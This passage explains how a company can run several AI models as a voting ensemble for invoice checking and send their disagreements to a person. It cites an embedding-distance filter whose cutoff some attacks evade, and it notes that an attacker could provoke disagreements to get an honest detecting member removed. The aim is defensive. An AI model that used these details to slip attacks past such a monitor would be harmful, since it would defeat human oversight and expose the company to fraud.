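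Disagreement is harder to define when members write explanations. Xu and colleagues converted explanations into points in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and tried to exclude any that were too far from the rest. This failed because the honest explanations varied too much. The cutoff was an angle of 0.65 radians from the centre, but a tenth of the honest explanations were more than 0.99 away, while typical attacks were between 0.58 and 0.85. A stricter output format made the honest explanations about twenty times more alike and left the attacks as far away as before, so the attacks could be distinguished from them. A company that wants to refer disagreements to a person should therefore have members fill in fixed fields, such as the amount owed and the delivery date, instead of writing free text.

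To limit an overload, the company can give each supplier its own place in the queue, so that one supplier's suspicious invoices don't delay everyone else's. It can also check which member's votes most often send requests to a person. Removing that member automatically would be a mistake, because it may be the only one that notices the frauds, and an attacker could provoke disagreements to have it removed. Before removing it, the company should test it on requests whose right answers are already known.
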